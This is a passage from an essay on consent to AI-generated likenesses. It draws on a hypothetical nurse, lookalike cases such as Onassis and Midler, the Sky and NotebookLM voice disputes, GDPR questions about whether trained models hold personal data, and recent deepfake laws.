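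Passing the test would show that the model no longer had any special ability to depict him, though it might still be able to depict him from a photograph, as it could the withheld people. The nurse only ever faced the risk of being depicted from a photograph, so a comparison with an untrained model can't help her. Testers would have to try the altered model with photographs of her that the developer had never used, including old, blurred and edited ones, and ask her colleagues and patients whether they recognised her in the results. Good results would show that the model reliably refuses to depict her, as long as nobody replaces the altered parts. To remove the ability entirely, the developer would have to build a model that doesn't take faces from photographs, and then the nurse couldn't use it to edit her own photographs.

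## Who may consent when a likeness is shared or the person cannot decide?

A developer that removes the nurse's face from its model at her request treats the face as hers alone. But suppose she has an identical twin who sold a company a scan of her own face to use as an avatar. The twin consented properly, but nobody asked the nurse, who would have refused.

If people must consent to being representable, this case has no good answer, because the company can't build a model that can depict the twin but not the nurse. Either the nurse can stop her sister from licensing her own face, or the sister's permission makes the nurse representable too. Asking about consent to particular pictures is easier, because a picture can show one twin and not the other even though they look the same, but we then need to know what makes it a picture of that twin.

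### Whom an output depicts

Bariach and colleagues use the term *indexical sufficiency* for a model's capacity to generate a particular person's likeness from prior knowledge of that person rather than by chance. Usually this means a user can ask for the person by name. A model may have this capacity for the actor but lack it for the nurse until somebody adds an adapter for her. A tool that alters an uploaded photograph does not need this capacity.

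The term concerns where a likeness came from, so it helps with coincidental resemblances. Suppose a hospital abroad prompts an image model for "a friendly nurse" and gets a face that looks like our nurse. The model had no information about her, so the resemblance is an accident. If the same prompt returned the actor's face, he would have a stronger complaint, because the likeness came from his pictures in the training data. Bariach and colleagues describe a case where the prompt "person" produces a defamatory picture of somebody well known, and they think the developer is best placed to prevent it.

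But indexical sufficiency doesn't determine whom a picture depicts. A model that has learned only the twin's face can produce a picture that every patient takes for the nurse. Bariach and colleagues rely on viewers to settle whom a picture depicts, and the court cases they review show that viewers use much more than a face. One man sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was hidden, and the court left a jury to decide whether he was identifiable. Intention can matter too. A coffee advertisement in Israel used an actor who resembled George Clooney, who promoted a rival brand. Israel's Supreme Court held that a reasonable viewer would see no likeness, since the advertiser wanted to ridicule the rival and not to imitate Clooney.

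Resemblance alone therefore does little to settle whose consent is needed. If the company gives the twin's avatar the nurse's name, or puts the avatar in front of her hospital, the company is passing it off as the nurse. It also matters who judges the resemblance. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, the most demanding test of resemblance requires a judge who knows the person. The twins' mother might tell them apart when a patient could not.

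### Doubles hired to be mistaken for someone

In 1983 Christian Dior advertised its clothes with a photograph of an imaginary wedding. Among the guests were several real celebrities and Barbara Reynolds, a congressman's appointments secretary who looked remarkably like Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis. Onassis never endorsed products, and the advertisers knew she was very unlikely to agree, so they hired Reynolds through a celebrity lookalike agency.

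New York law prohibited using a living person's "name, portrait or picture" in advertising without written consent. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior*, the defendants had used an Onassis lookalike who agreed to appear, and they argued that the law should be read literally. Judge Greenfield (1984) ruled that a "portrait or picture" includes a close and purposeful resemblance, because otherwise an advertiser could hire a double after a celebrity refused.

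Reynolds protested that nobody could stop her from using her own face. Greenfield replied that courts already stop people from trading under their own names when this confuses customers. His preliminary injunction barred her only from posing as Onassis in commercial advertisements, and she could still use the resemblance at parties, on television and in plays. He left open whether advertisers' liability extended to a separate right of publicity, and whether Onassis was a fit subject for social satire. An appeal court affirmed the decision in 1985, according to a later New York court ruling.

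Greenfield thought that New York's statute left imitators free to copy a voice. Four years later, a federal appeals court applying California law protected a singer's voice from imitation. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had licensed the song, and Hedwig had agreed to the work.

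Judge Noonan (1988), in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co*, accepted that California's statute didn't help Midler, because the commercial used Hedwig's voice, not hers. But he held that sellers commit a civil wrong under the state's judge-made law if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He declined to hold that every imitation in an advertisement was unlawful, and sent the case back for trial.

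In both cases the double's consent was real, but it wasn't enough to permit an advertisement designed to make people think of somebody else. Neither judge gave the celebrity control over everything the double did. Noonan's rule would give the nurse little protection, since her voice isn't widely known.

### Sky, NotebookLM and a "heroic sounding voice"

The dispute over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, is harder because OpenAI apparently didn't set out to hire a double. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the company put out a casting call in May 2023 and recorded the five chosen actors that summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first approached Scarlett Johansson about becoming a sixth voice that September. She declined, and OpenAI released Sky a week later. In May 2024 Altman asked her again, three days before OpenAI presented a new model. He responded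 to the demonstration by tweeting "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI assistant.

Many people thought OpenAI's Sky voice sounded like Johansson. She hired lawyers and said OpenAI then "reluctantly" agreed to remove the voice (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said it had paused the voice out of respect for her.

The Washington Post listened to brief recordings of the hired actress's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky (*OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*). Her agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her, and the actress said people who knew her closely had never compared her to Johansson. The lawyer Mark Humphrey said a jury would probably have to decide whether Sky was identifiable as Johansson, and that Altman's tweet and his approaches to Johansson counted against the company. OpenAI withdrew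 the voice before any court considered the question.

OpenAI may have cast the voice innocently and created the problem later with the tweet, which invited people to hear the voice as the assistant in the film. If so, the fair remedy was to stop alluding to the film and keep the voice. Instead, OpenAI paused the voice, and an actress who said she had been well informed about the job lost her place in the product. OpenAI had promised to pay its voice actors for as long as it used their voices, so the pause may also have cost her money.

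David Greene, a former presenter on the American network NPR, sued Google in January 2026 over the male host in NotebookLM, a tool that turns a user's documents into a podcast. He alleges that the host has his tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google denies this and says that it hired a professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. According to the same report, the lawsuit cites a forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on Greene's recordings, which is close to even odds if it is a probability.

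Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying recordings and so fell under copyright law. In July, Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He reasoned that Greene was complaining about the voice the product produced, regardless of what went into it. He also rejected Google's attempt to confine the Midler decision to human imitators. In October, a California judge overruled Google's demurrer, an objection that the complaint had no legal basis even if the alleged facts were true (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). The case can continue, but no court has yet decided whether Google imitated Greene. If Google's actor just happens to sound like him, Greene will struggle to show the deliberate imitation that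 Noonan required.

A Berlin court put more weight on what listeners believed. Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis into German, sued a YouTuber who had used an AI tool to generate a "heroic sounding voice" for two videos criticising the German government. Commenters recognised the voice as Lehmann's, according to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*. According to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims 'Yippee-ki-yay' to AI-voice cloning* (2025), the YouTuber replied that he had bought the voice along with the right to use it. In August 2025 the court ruled for Lehmann because a significant part of the public had taken the voice for his, and it awarded him €4,000. The law firm SKW Schwarz explains that German law can protect a speaker against mere imitation if it is deceptive enough that others attribute it to him. This protects Lehmann better than Noonan's rule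 would, but a customer who picks a voice from a menu without knowing whom it resembles also risks liability.

### What each rule would cost

One possible rule is that nobody has an exclusive right in a resemblance. The twin, Reynolds and the Sky actress could then license their own faces and voices for any purpose. But this rule would reopen the loophole that Greenfield closed, and generative models make it wider. An advertiser once had to hire a soundalike such as Hedwig for each song, but now a few recording sessions can supply a voice that can be made to say anything for years.

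At the other extreme, everyone whom an output resembles could have a veto. Either twin could then stop the other from selling an avatar. Invented faces would be almost unusable. Suppose one person in ten million looks enough like an invented face to complain. Among eight billion people, about 800 could veto it, and the company would have no way to find them and ask. Most would never hear of the picture. The people most likely to use their vetoes would be famous and have lawyers, so this rule would mainly give celebrities control over unknown people who look or sound like them.

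A third rule, close to what Greenfield and Noonan decided, gives people a right only against outputs that somebody presents as them. The twin could sell her avatar, but nobody could use it to impersonate the nurse. This rule makes outcomes less certain, because how an output is presented depends on captions, audiences and intentions, and anyone can repost a video without its caption. The hospital abroad did nothing wrong by using its invented nurse. Keeping the picture after learning that patients took her for the real nurse would be harder to excuse, since a new face costs almost nothing.

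This third rule seems the best of the three, but it is too narrow. A colleague who makes a sexual picture from the nurse's photograph shouldn't escape the rule by labelling it a fake or claiming it shows her twin. The rule should also cover outputs that somebody makes from a person's own name, pictures or recordings without her agreement, however the maker presents them. Even then, the twin might agree to a sexual picture of herself that patients take for the nurse. A caption naming the twin would correct the mistake, if she were willing to be named. Otherwise the nurse would have to put up with some embarrassment, because the only way to prevent it would be to give her control over pictures of her sister's body.

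### What heirs may permit

Sora required users to make a cameo before friends could use their likeness, which a dead person can't do. Within three weeks of the app's launch, users had made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police, according to Michigan Public (2025). His daughter Bernice King complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused depictions of him.

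OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness. Valinsky reported in *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. Deepfakes After His Family Complained* that representatives or estate owners could ask OpenAI not to use a likeness. This opt-out did not protect dead people whose families hadn't heard of Sora or didn't know whom to contact.

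Heirs who answer for a dead person may be reporting what he wanted, protecting their own feelings, or managing a valuable asset. Only in the first case are they expressing anything like his consent. In the 1890s a relative of a Mrs Schuyler tried to stop a women's association from exhibiting a statue of her. According to the court's account in *Schuyler v. Curtis*, nobody had asked her husband and brother, who were alive when the association planned the statue. New York's highest court ruled against the relative in 1895, holding that Mrs Schuyler's right of privacy, if she had one, ended with her death and that relatives could sue only to protect their own feelings. Some places have since given heirs rights of their own, but Princess Diana's estate had no such claim even in a California court, according to the law firm Venable, because Britain, where she had lived, recognised none.

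A family's refusal is easier to justify than its permission. Bernice King can object to fake videos of her father on her own behalf, because they hurt her too. But if his heirs licensed a replica of him to campaign against civil rights laws, that would still wrong him, assuming the dead can be wronged. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on digital duplicates of Holocaust witnesses, raises a similar case, in which a duplicate promotes a political cause that the dead person was known to oppose. Inheriting someone's property doesn't give heirs the authority to change that person's opinions. They can reasonably permit uses that the person agreed to while alive, or that there is good evidence the person would have accepted.

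A family's right to refuse needs limits too. Otherwise a dictator's grandchildren could block a documentary that reconstructed his crimes, just as the corrupt mayor could block the comedy sketch about him. A family has a stronger claim against realistic footage that viewers may mistake for real, or that serves only to degrade the dead person, than against history and satire. The actor can make his family's decision easier by leaving written instructions about his replica. The nurse has probably never thought about it, so her family would have to guess what she wanted.

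### What parents may permit

A child's situation differs because she will later be able to speak for herself. Parents already make many decisions about her likeness, such as whether she appears in a school photograph or a cereal advertisement. A father makes a similar decision when he creates a video of his six-year-old daughter as an astronaut and shows it to her grandparents. But no parent has the authority to permit sexual images of a child. Bariach and colleagues put these images in a separate category because societies treat making them as harmful in itself, even if nobody shares them.

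Cases are harder when a parent's permission was lawful but the child later objects to it. When Brooke Shields was ten, her mother signed unrestricted consents for a photographer who took nude pictures of her in a bath. As a teenager, Shields tried to stop him from using them. In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court held that she couldn't cancel her mother's consent, since the statute allowed a parent to give it. The ruling let photographers and publishers rely on a parent's signature even when the child later objected.

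The argument for letting her revoke consent is stronger than it is for an adult. Even if adults can bind their future selves, a child whose parent signed for her made no such commitment, so it is difficult to see why the signature should bind her at 18. Revocation also takes less from other people with a digital replica than with Shields's photographs. A studio that made a replica of a child actor could keep the finished film and lose only the right to generate new performances. The permission could lapse on her eighteenth birthday unless she renewed it. Studios would pay less for a replica with that limit, and the lost income would matter to some families.

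This works only while somebody can still delete the replica or block its use, which rules out models that anyone can download. Parents shouldn't be able to consent to a developer putting their child's face into such a model, even if adults may consent for themselves.

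## Does data protection law give people a say over a trained model?

The celebrities, heirs and parents in these disputes relied mostly on contracts or on laws about a person's likeness. The nurse has no contract, and nobody pays for her likeness. But if she lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her rights over her photographs as data, even if nobody has misused them. Lawyers disagree about whether these rights extend to a model already trained on the photographs.

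### What the GDPR requires

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A photograph of the nurse or a recording of her voice is personal data even without her name, if somebody could work out who she is by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company needs one of six lawful bases to collect such data, store it or train a model on it. Consent is one, and the others include a contract with the person, a legal duty and the company's own legitimate interests.

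The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that the law doesn't rank these bases. So if a basis other than consent applies, a developer can train on the nurse's pictures without asking her.

If the developer does rely on consent, the nurse's agreement must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so neither silence nor a pre-ticked box is enough. She can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful. This right to withdraw is closer to Sun's view of consent over one's body than to the fixed-term licences that performers' unions negotiate. A studio that wants certainty about an actor's replica would probably try to rely on its contract with him instead.

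Most training on web data relies on legitimate interests, which requires the company to meet three conditions:

- it has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest;
- it needs the data, because no less intrusive method would do;
- the interests and rights of the people in the data don't override its own.

The last condition, the balancing test, depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. The EDPB warns that a line in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that they could. A company can improve its case by limiting the effects on people, for example by giving them time to refuse between collecting their pictures and training on them, or by adding controls against making deepfakes.

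A person can object to processing based on legitimate interests, for reasons relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. She can also ask it to erase her data if her objection succeeds, if she withdraws consent or if the company had no right to use the data. Erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, so a corrupt mayor can't simply have a comedy sketch about him erased. In practice, a company that relies on legitimate interests offers an opt-out, though it has to pass the balancing test even if nobody objects.

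The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify someone, and they normally require explicit consent. The numbers that face-recognition software derives from a photograph can be biometric data, though an ordinary photograph isn't. A registry that searches videos for the nurse's face is identifying her, so it needs her explicit consent. An image generator may derive much the same numbers from her photograph, but it does so to draw her, so its developer could argue that the stricter rules don't apply. Read literally, the law might therefore require clearer consent to find fakes of her than to make them.

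### What objecting achieved in Cologne

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, starting on 27 May. According to Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI, 2025), the material included photographs, videos and captions from past years. Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered forms for objecting. A consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. heise online's *Meta may use user data for AI training* reports that the association was concerned, among other things, that data is hard to get back once a model has learned from it.

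The court refused on 23 May. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an assistant adapted to regional customs, and found that anonymised or artificial data would not work as well. The posts were already public and could be found through search engines. Meta also removed some identifying details before training. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) considers the reasoning important for any company that wants to train AI on its customers' data.

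The court partly agreed with the consumer association about what users could expect. It found that they could reasonably expect AI training only on what they had posted since 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to begin. But it thought people with older posts were protected well enough because they could object or make their posts private. Meta had told users by email and in its apps, and gave them about six weeks to act. That was much better notice than people got for Muse Image a year later.

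Users who objected kept the contents of their own accounts out of the training data. The court acknowledged that objecting was much less effective at keeping out pictures of them in other people's accounts. If the nurse appears in her friend's public album, those pictures stay out only if the friend objects or changes the album's settings. If the hospital posts her portrait on its Facebook page, nobody can object, because Meta didn't offer the form for institutions' accounts. The nurse could do everything Meta asked of her and still have most of her dozen pictures in the training data. The court thought the intrusion on people in her position was slight enough to accept.

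Some posts also reveal sensitive information, such as details about health, which companies may not normally process without explicit consent or another special justification. For sensitive posts about other people, the court held that this ban would apply only once the person in question asked Meta to remove the data. It drew on a ruling about search engines by the EU's highest court, and said it might have to refer the question to that court in full proceedings.

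The ruling is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025), but the court reached it in a quick interim procedure. It considered only the effects of training and left people to bring separate claims over any effects the finished AI might have on them. The law professor Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, calls the decision an extreme example of weighing interests on the basis of unproven assertions. She also suspects that the court didn't understand that Meta was training a general-purpose model. Her criticism matters for likenesses because, although training doesn't make the nurse's holiday picture any more public, a model that could generate new pictures of her would expose her to something that her public posts did not.

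### Does the model itself contain personal data?

Once training is over, the nurse's rights over the model depend on whether it contains personal data about her. If so, the developer is processing that data whenever it stores, runs or sells the model, and she can object or ask for erasure. If not, she has rights over the training pictures and any output that shows her, but not over the model itself.

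*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), defends the second answer for language models. A language model splits text into fragments called tokens and learns how likely each is to follow others. In the paper's example, a typical system splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these fragments is about anyone, and the model learns only that "ller" often follows "Mü" in certain contexts. The authority contrasts this with a car's identification number, which is also a string of characters but exists to identify one car and, through it, the owner.

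Researchers have made language models repeat personal details from their training data. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) replied that a plausible detail might be a coincidence, and that proving otherwise takes expertise, money and access to the training data. Since the law considers only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, extracting details this way might not count. The authority concluded that nobody could demand erasure of their data from a language model itself, and that a company could lawfully use a model even if its developer had trained it unlawfully.

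The EDPB took a different view five months later. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. National authorities should judge this case by case, considering every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may want more testing for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can use.

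Some models can never count as anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. By the same reasoning, an adapter trained on the nurse's face and a studio's replica of the actor both contain personal data.

The answer is less clear for a general image model, but the actor has a good argument. If a user types his name and gets his face, they have obtained personal data with an ordinary request. Output filters would make this less likely, but the assessment must also consider people with direct access to the model, who can bypass the filters. The nurse's name, by contrast, doesn't produce her face, and there may be no realistic way to get anything about her out of the model. The model as a whole still isn't anonymous, because of people like the actor, but that doesn't give her any data of her own to erase.

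Hamburg's paper covered only language models, and its arguments apply poorly to the actor's face. Anyone can generate a close likeness of him by typing his name, without an attack, expertise or access to the training data. Because the likeness appears every time, it is not a coincidence. No single number in the model is about him, but the EDPB replies that information can relate to a person even when software has encoded it in a form that hides the connection.

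The Hamburg authority may no longer hold its view. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that it expressly gave the view up at the Cologne hearing. According to the lawyer Moos (2025), a court in Schleswig took the view later in 2025, in another case about Meta's training, that personal data appearing in the output must also be in the model. Moos still considered the question open. In a copyright case the same year, a Munich court found that song lyrics were present in the parameters of OpenAI's language models. That case went to appeal. Copyright law has a different test, but the finding makes it harder to argue that parameters are only statistics.

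The law firm VISCHER takes a position in between. It treats the prompt as the key that identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on how likely people are to use that prompt in a given application. On this view, the same image model might contain the actor's data when a public website runs it but not when a factory uses it to draw machine parts. This fits the GDPR's focus on the means of identification that are reasonably likely to be used, but it offers people little reassurance once a developer has released the model for anyone to use.

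### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB says that if a developer trained a model without a lawful basis and personal data remains in it, authorities must consider that breach when they judge whether running the model is lawful. Another company that adopts the model should do its own checks, for example on where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a breach. But if the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't affect its later use.

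Authorities can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order has to be proportionate, and an authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem. One unlawfully used portrait of the nurse would hardly justify destroying a model that millions of people use, though a whole dataset of private photographs might.

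### One request, from dataset to output

Suppose the nurse finds her hospital portrait in a developer's training data. She objects because a former partner is harassing her, and asks for the picture to be erased. The developer has a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

Her rights over the dataset are clear. The developer would struggle to show a compelling need for one portrait among billions, so it must delete the picture. It must also tell anyone it gave the dataset to about the deletion, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Deleting the picture is easy if she supplies its web address. To find other copies, the developer would have to search for her face, which requires her explicit consent. It should also keep the address on a list of pictures to skip, or it may collect the portrait again.

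The dispute over the *model* matters less to her than to the actor. On Hamburg's old view she has no claim, and on the EDPB's view she probably has none either, since nobody can realistically extract her data. The actor would have a claim on the EDPB's view, but the GDPR doesn't specify how a developer should erase a face from a model. The developer could retrain the model without his pictures, or use unlearning methods that often suppress a likeness more than they remove it. Pesch, writing about language models, says that removing data is usually possible but laborious, although developers sometimes claim it is impossible. She adds that removing one person's data may make other people's easier to extract, so a filter may sometimes serve a person's interests well enough. Meta's offer at the Cologne hearing was weaker. It would leave deleted data out of future training so that the data's influence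 would fade.

She has most to gain at the *output* stage. A colleague downloads the same portrait from the hospital website, uploads it to an image generator and asks for a humiliating picture of her. Both the upload and the result are personal data, and Hamburg and the EDPB agree that her rights apply here. The company that runs the generator must normally delete its copies if she asks and it has no overriding reason to keep them. Preventing the next picture is harder, because the company would have to recognise her face in new uploads.

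The GDPR may not apply to the colleague himself. It exempts purely personal or household activity, which could cover a picture he makes at home and keeps on his phone. If he posts the picture on a public page, the exemption no longer applies.

### Why an output can be personal data when the model is not

A recognisable drawing of the nurse contains information about her, even though the pencil that drew it does not. The GDPR's definition of personal data depends on whether information relates to an identifiable person, not on whether it came from a model's parameters, an uploaded photograph or somebody's imagination.

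Information doesn't have to be true to be personal data. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate personal data, which would make no sense if inaccurate data weren't personal. Pesch notes that a language model can produce false statements about people who never appeared in its training data when a user's prompt mentions them. Similarly, when users asked Grok to undress women in photographs, the fake pictures it produced were about those women. A sexual fake is arguably even sensitive data about someone's sex life, since the EU's highest court has held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct.

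This shows a gap in the Schleswig court's inference from a model's output to what the model contains. The inference holds for the actor if the user supplied only his name, because his face must then have come from the model, but it fails for the nurse because the user supplied her face with the request.

### The ruling that would settle the dispute

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the GDPR means for every member state. In 2024 HmbBfDI noted that the Court had not ruled on whether language models or similar technologies store personal data, and German decisions since then have not settled the question. The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities but doesn't bind courts, and the Cologne judges said they couldn't refer a question to the Court of Justice in interim proceedings.

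In a useful test case, someone like the actor would ask a developer to erase him from an image model that draws him when users type his name, and the developer would refuse, arguing that the model contains no data about him. A national court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the parameters are personal data about him if an ordinary user can get his face this way. It could also ask whether, if so, a filter satisfies his right to erasure or the developer must change the model. A case about a chatbot would settle less, because the judges might rely on features of language models, such as tokens, that matter less for pictures of faces.

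If the court found personal data in the model, it could accept filters as a remedy or require developers to change the model itself. Neither ruling would help the nurse much. Accepting filters would also do little to protect the actor from models that people run at home. Requiring changes would give developers a strong reason not to release models for download, since they can't change other people's copies.

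### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may change the rules before such a case arrives. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as meant to cut businesses' compliance costs. Its changes to the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026, but as of December 2026 its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and then Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text.

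EU member states want a new article confirming that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that many developers already rely on this basis, so the article would put a contested practice into law. The privacy group noyb objects to the change in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), saying it creates "massive loopholes for AI".

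The article would not decide whether a model contains personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the disagreement over models would continue. It matters more to the nurse whether the final law keeps the Commission draft's unconditional right to object to AI training. With that right, she would no longer have to explain her particular situation, but she would still have to find out who was using her pictures.

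### Illinois and captured faces

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company must get a person's consent, in a written release, before collecting a biometric identifier such as a fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face geometry. It must first tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. People can sue over a violation without proving any further harm, for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Since 2024, a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person in the same way owes that person only one such payment.

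The legislature was thinking of measurements that companies capture from real people, such as a fingerprint at a supermarket checkout. The Act excludes photographs, although some federal courts have allowed claims about face geometry that software extracted from photographs. The Act doesn't mention generated faces or voices. A fake picture of the nurse isn't a scan of her face. If a cloned voice fools her bank's voice check, neither the bank nor the forger collected that voice from her, though making the clone may have involved collecting a voiceprint.

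The Act could therefore apply to how somebody makes a fake, though not to the fake itself. If an image generator runs the nurse's photograph through a face-recognition network, she could argue that it has scanned her face geometry without a release. Her colleague's assurance that she agreed wouldn't be enough, because the release has to come from her or someone she has authorised. The company might reply that it never used the resulting numbers to identify anyone. That defence has some support from *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court held that Facebook's numerical descriptions of non-users' faces fell outside the Act because they couldn't identify those people. The defence would be harder to make for a face generator's numbers, because the network that produces them was trained to match photographs of the same person.

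If her argument succeeded, she would have a stronger right to be asked than the GDPR gives her, at least when a tool measures her face. The Act also covers both individuals and companies, and it has no general exemption for what people do at home. But a system could make the same picture without her permission if it copied her face without producing anything a court would call a scan.

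## What do personality rights and digital replica laws require consent for?

Data protection and biometric laws mostly concern how people handle the nurse's photograph. If a colleague posts a realistic video of her telling patients to stop taking their medicine, she will probably care more about the video than about how he handled the photograph. Many countries have older laws about who may use a person's name, face or voice, and since 2024 several legislatures have written or proposed new ones for digital replicas. These laws and proposals differ on which act needs consent and whether a person can sell the right to give it.

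### Dignity and property

In most of continental Europe, control over one's image is a personality right. It protects a person's dignity or privacy, and she generally can't transfer it. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) describes where the right comes from. The European Court of Human Rights derives it from the right to respect for private life, and French judges developed it from an article on privacy in the Civil Code. A 1907 German statute requires consent to distribute or publicly display a person's picture, with exceptions for matters such as current events. German courts have added a broader right of personality based on the constitution. Britain has no general right of this kind.

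Personality rights are mainly defensive. A nurse can use them to stop others from publishing her picture, even if nobody would pay for it. An actor can earn money by agreeing to particular uses of his face, but he keeps the right itself.

American law also protects privacy, and many states have added a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. The name comes from *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps*, a 1953 dispute between two chewing gum companies over baseball cards. Haelan had exclusive contracts to use certain players' photographs, and its rival used photographs of some of the same players. A federal appeals court held that a player has a separate right in the publicity value of his photograph, and that he can grant it exclusively to a company, which can then act against competitors. The court rejected the rival's argument that a player had only a personal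 right not to have his feelings hurt, which would have made his contract with Haelan just a promise not to sue.

A player with only a personal right can permit Haelan to print his picture, but everyone else still has to ask him. Once he has granted an exclusive right, other companies may need Haelan's agreement, whatever he wants. Sun similarly distinguishes consent over one's body, which must stay revocable, from consent over property, which need not.

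### Which act needs consent

Cyprus passed a law on deepfakes in March 2026, and Denmark's government has proposed a similar one. In the United States, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images, in 2025. The Senate is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a national right over digital replicas. The European Union's AI Act now bans systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The table lists what each measure requires consent for, leaving aside exceptions such as satire.

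| Measure | Training a model | Offering a tool | Making an output | Publishing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, law | No | No | No | Yes, if it could pass as real |
| Denmark, bill | No | No | No | Yes, if it could pass as real |
| NO FAKES Act, US bill | No | Only if mainly designed for unauthorised replicas | No | Yes |
| ELVIS Act, Tennessee | No | Only if that is its main purpose | No | Yes |
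| Take It Down Act, US | No | No | No | Yes, if intimate |
| EU ban on intimate deepfake systems | No | Yes, for intimate content | Not for private users | No |

None of these measures requires consent for training. In Europe the GDPR governs training, usually without requiring consent, and California's legislature dropped the training clause from AB 2602. So a developer would not need the actor's consent under these measures to offer a general model that draws him whenever a user types his name, provided the model did not produce intimate pictures of him. Legislators have mostly adopted the third view, that consent is needed for particular depictions.

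The American rules on tools come closest to requiring consent for representability itself. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act would prohibit offering a product or service primarily designed to create unauthorised deepfakes. An adapter trained on stills of the actor has hardly any other use, so sharing one without his consent would probably break this rule. The rule could apply to many of the 34,000 "Celebrity" files that Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai. But it would not cover a general image generator that accepts the nurse's photograph and also handles millions of requests for logos and landscapes. Her colleague is most likely to use that kind of tool.

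None of the likeness laws in the table cover making a picture and keeping it, but criminal law is stricter about sexual pictures. Hugenholtz (2026) notes in *Deepfakes* that creating a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without consent had become a crime in the United Kingdom by early 2026. Denmark's Criminal Code already punishes people who unjustifiably produce sexual material by manipulating someone's image, according to the Danish government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. In these countries, the law would protect the nurse even if her colleague never shared the picture. Both rules fit Benn's argument that making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent, though a legislator could support them simply because private files can leak.

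### Denmark's test of realism

Culture minister Zenia Stampe presented the Danish bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect around the new year. It still needed parliament's approval, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). Some commentators had been calling it a law long before then, perhaps because earlier plans gave start dates of 31 March and 1 July 2026.

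The draft that Denmark sent to the European Commission prohibits making a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without her prior consent. These characteristics include her face, voice and way of moving. The protection applies to everyone, including foreigners, and lasts until 50 years after the year of death. A separate provision protects performers against imitations of their performances.

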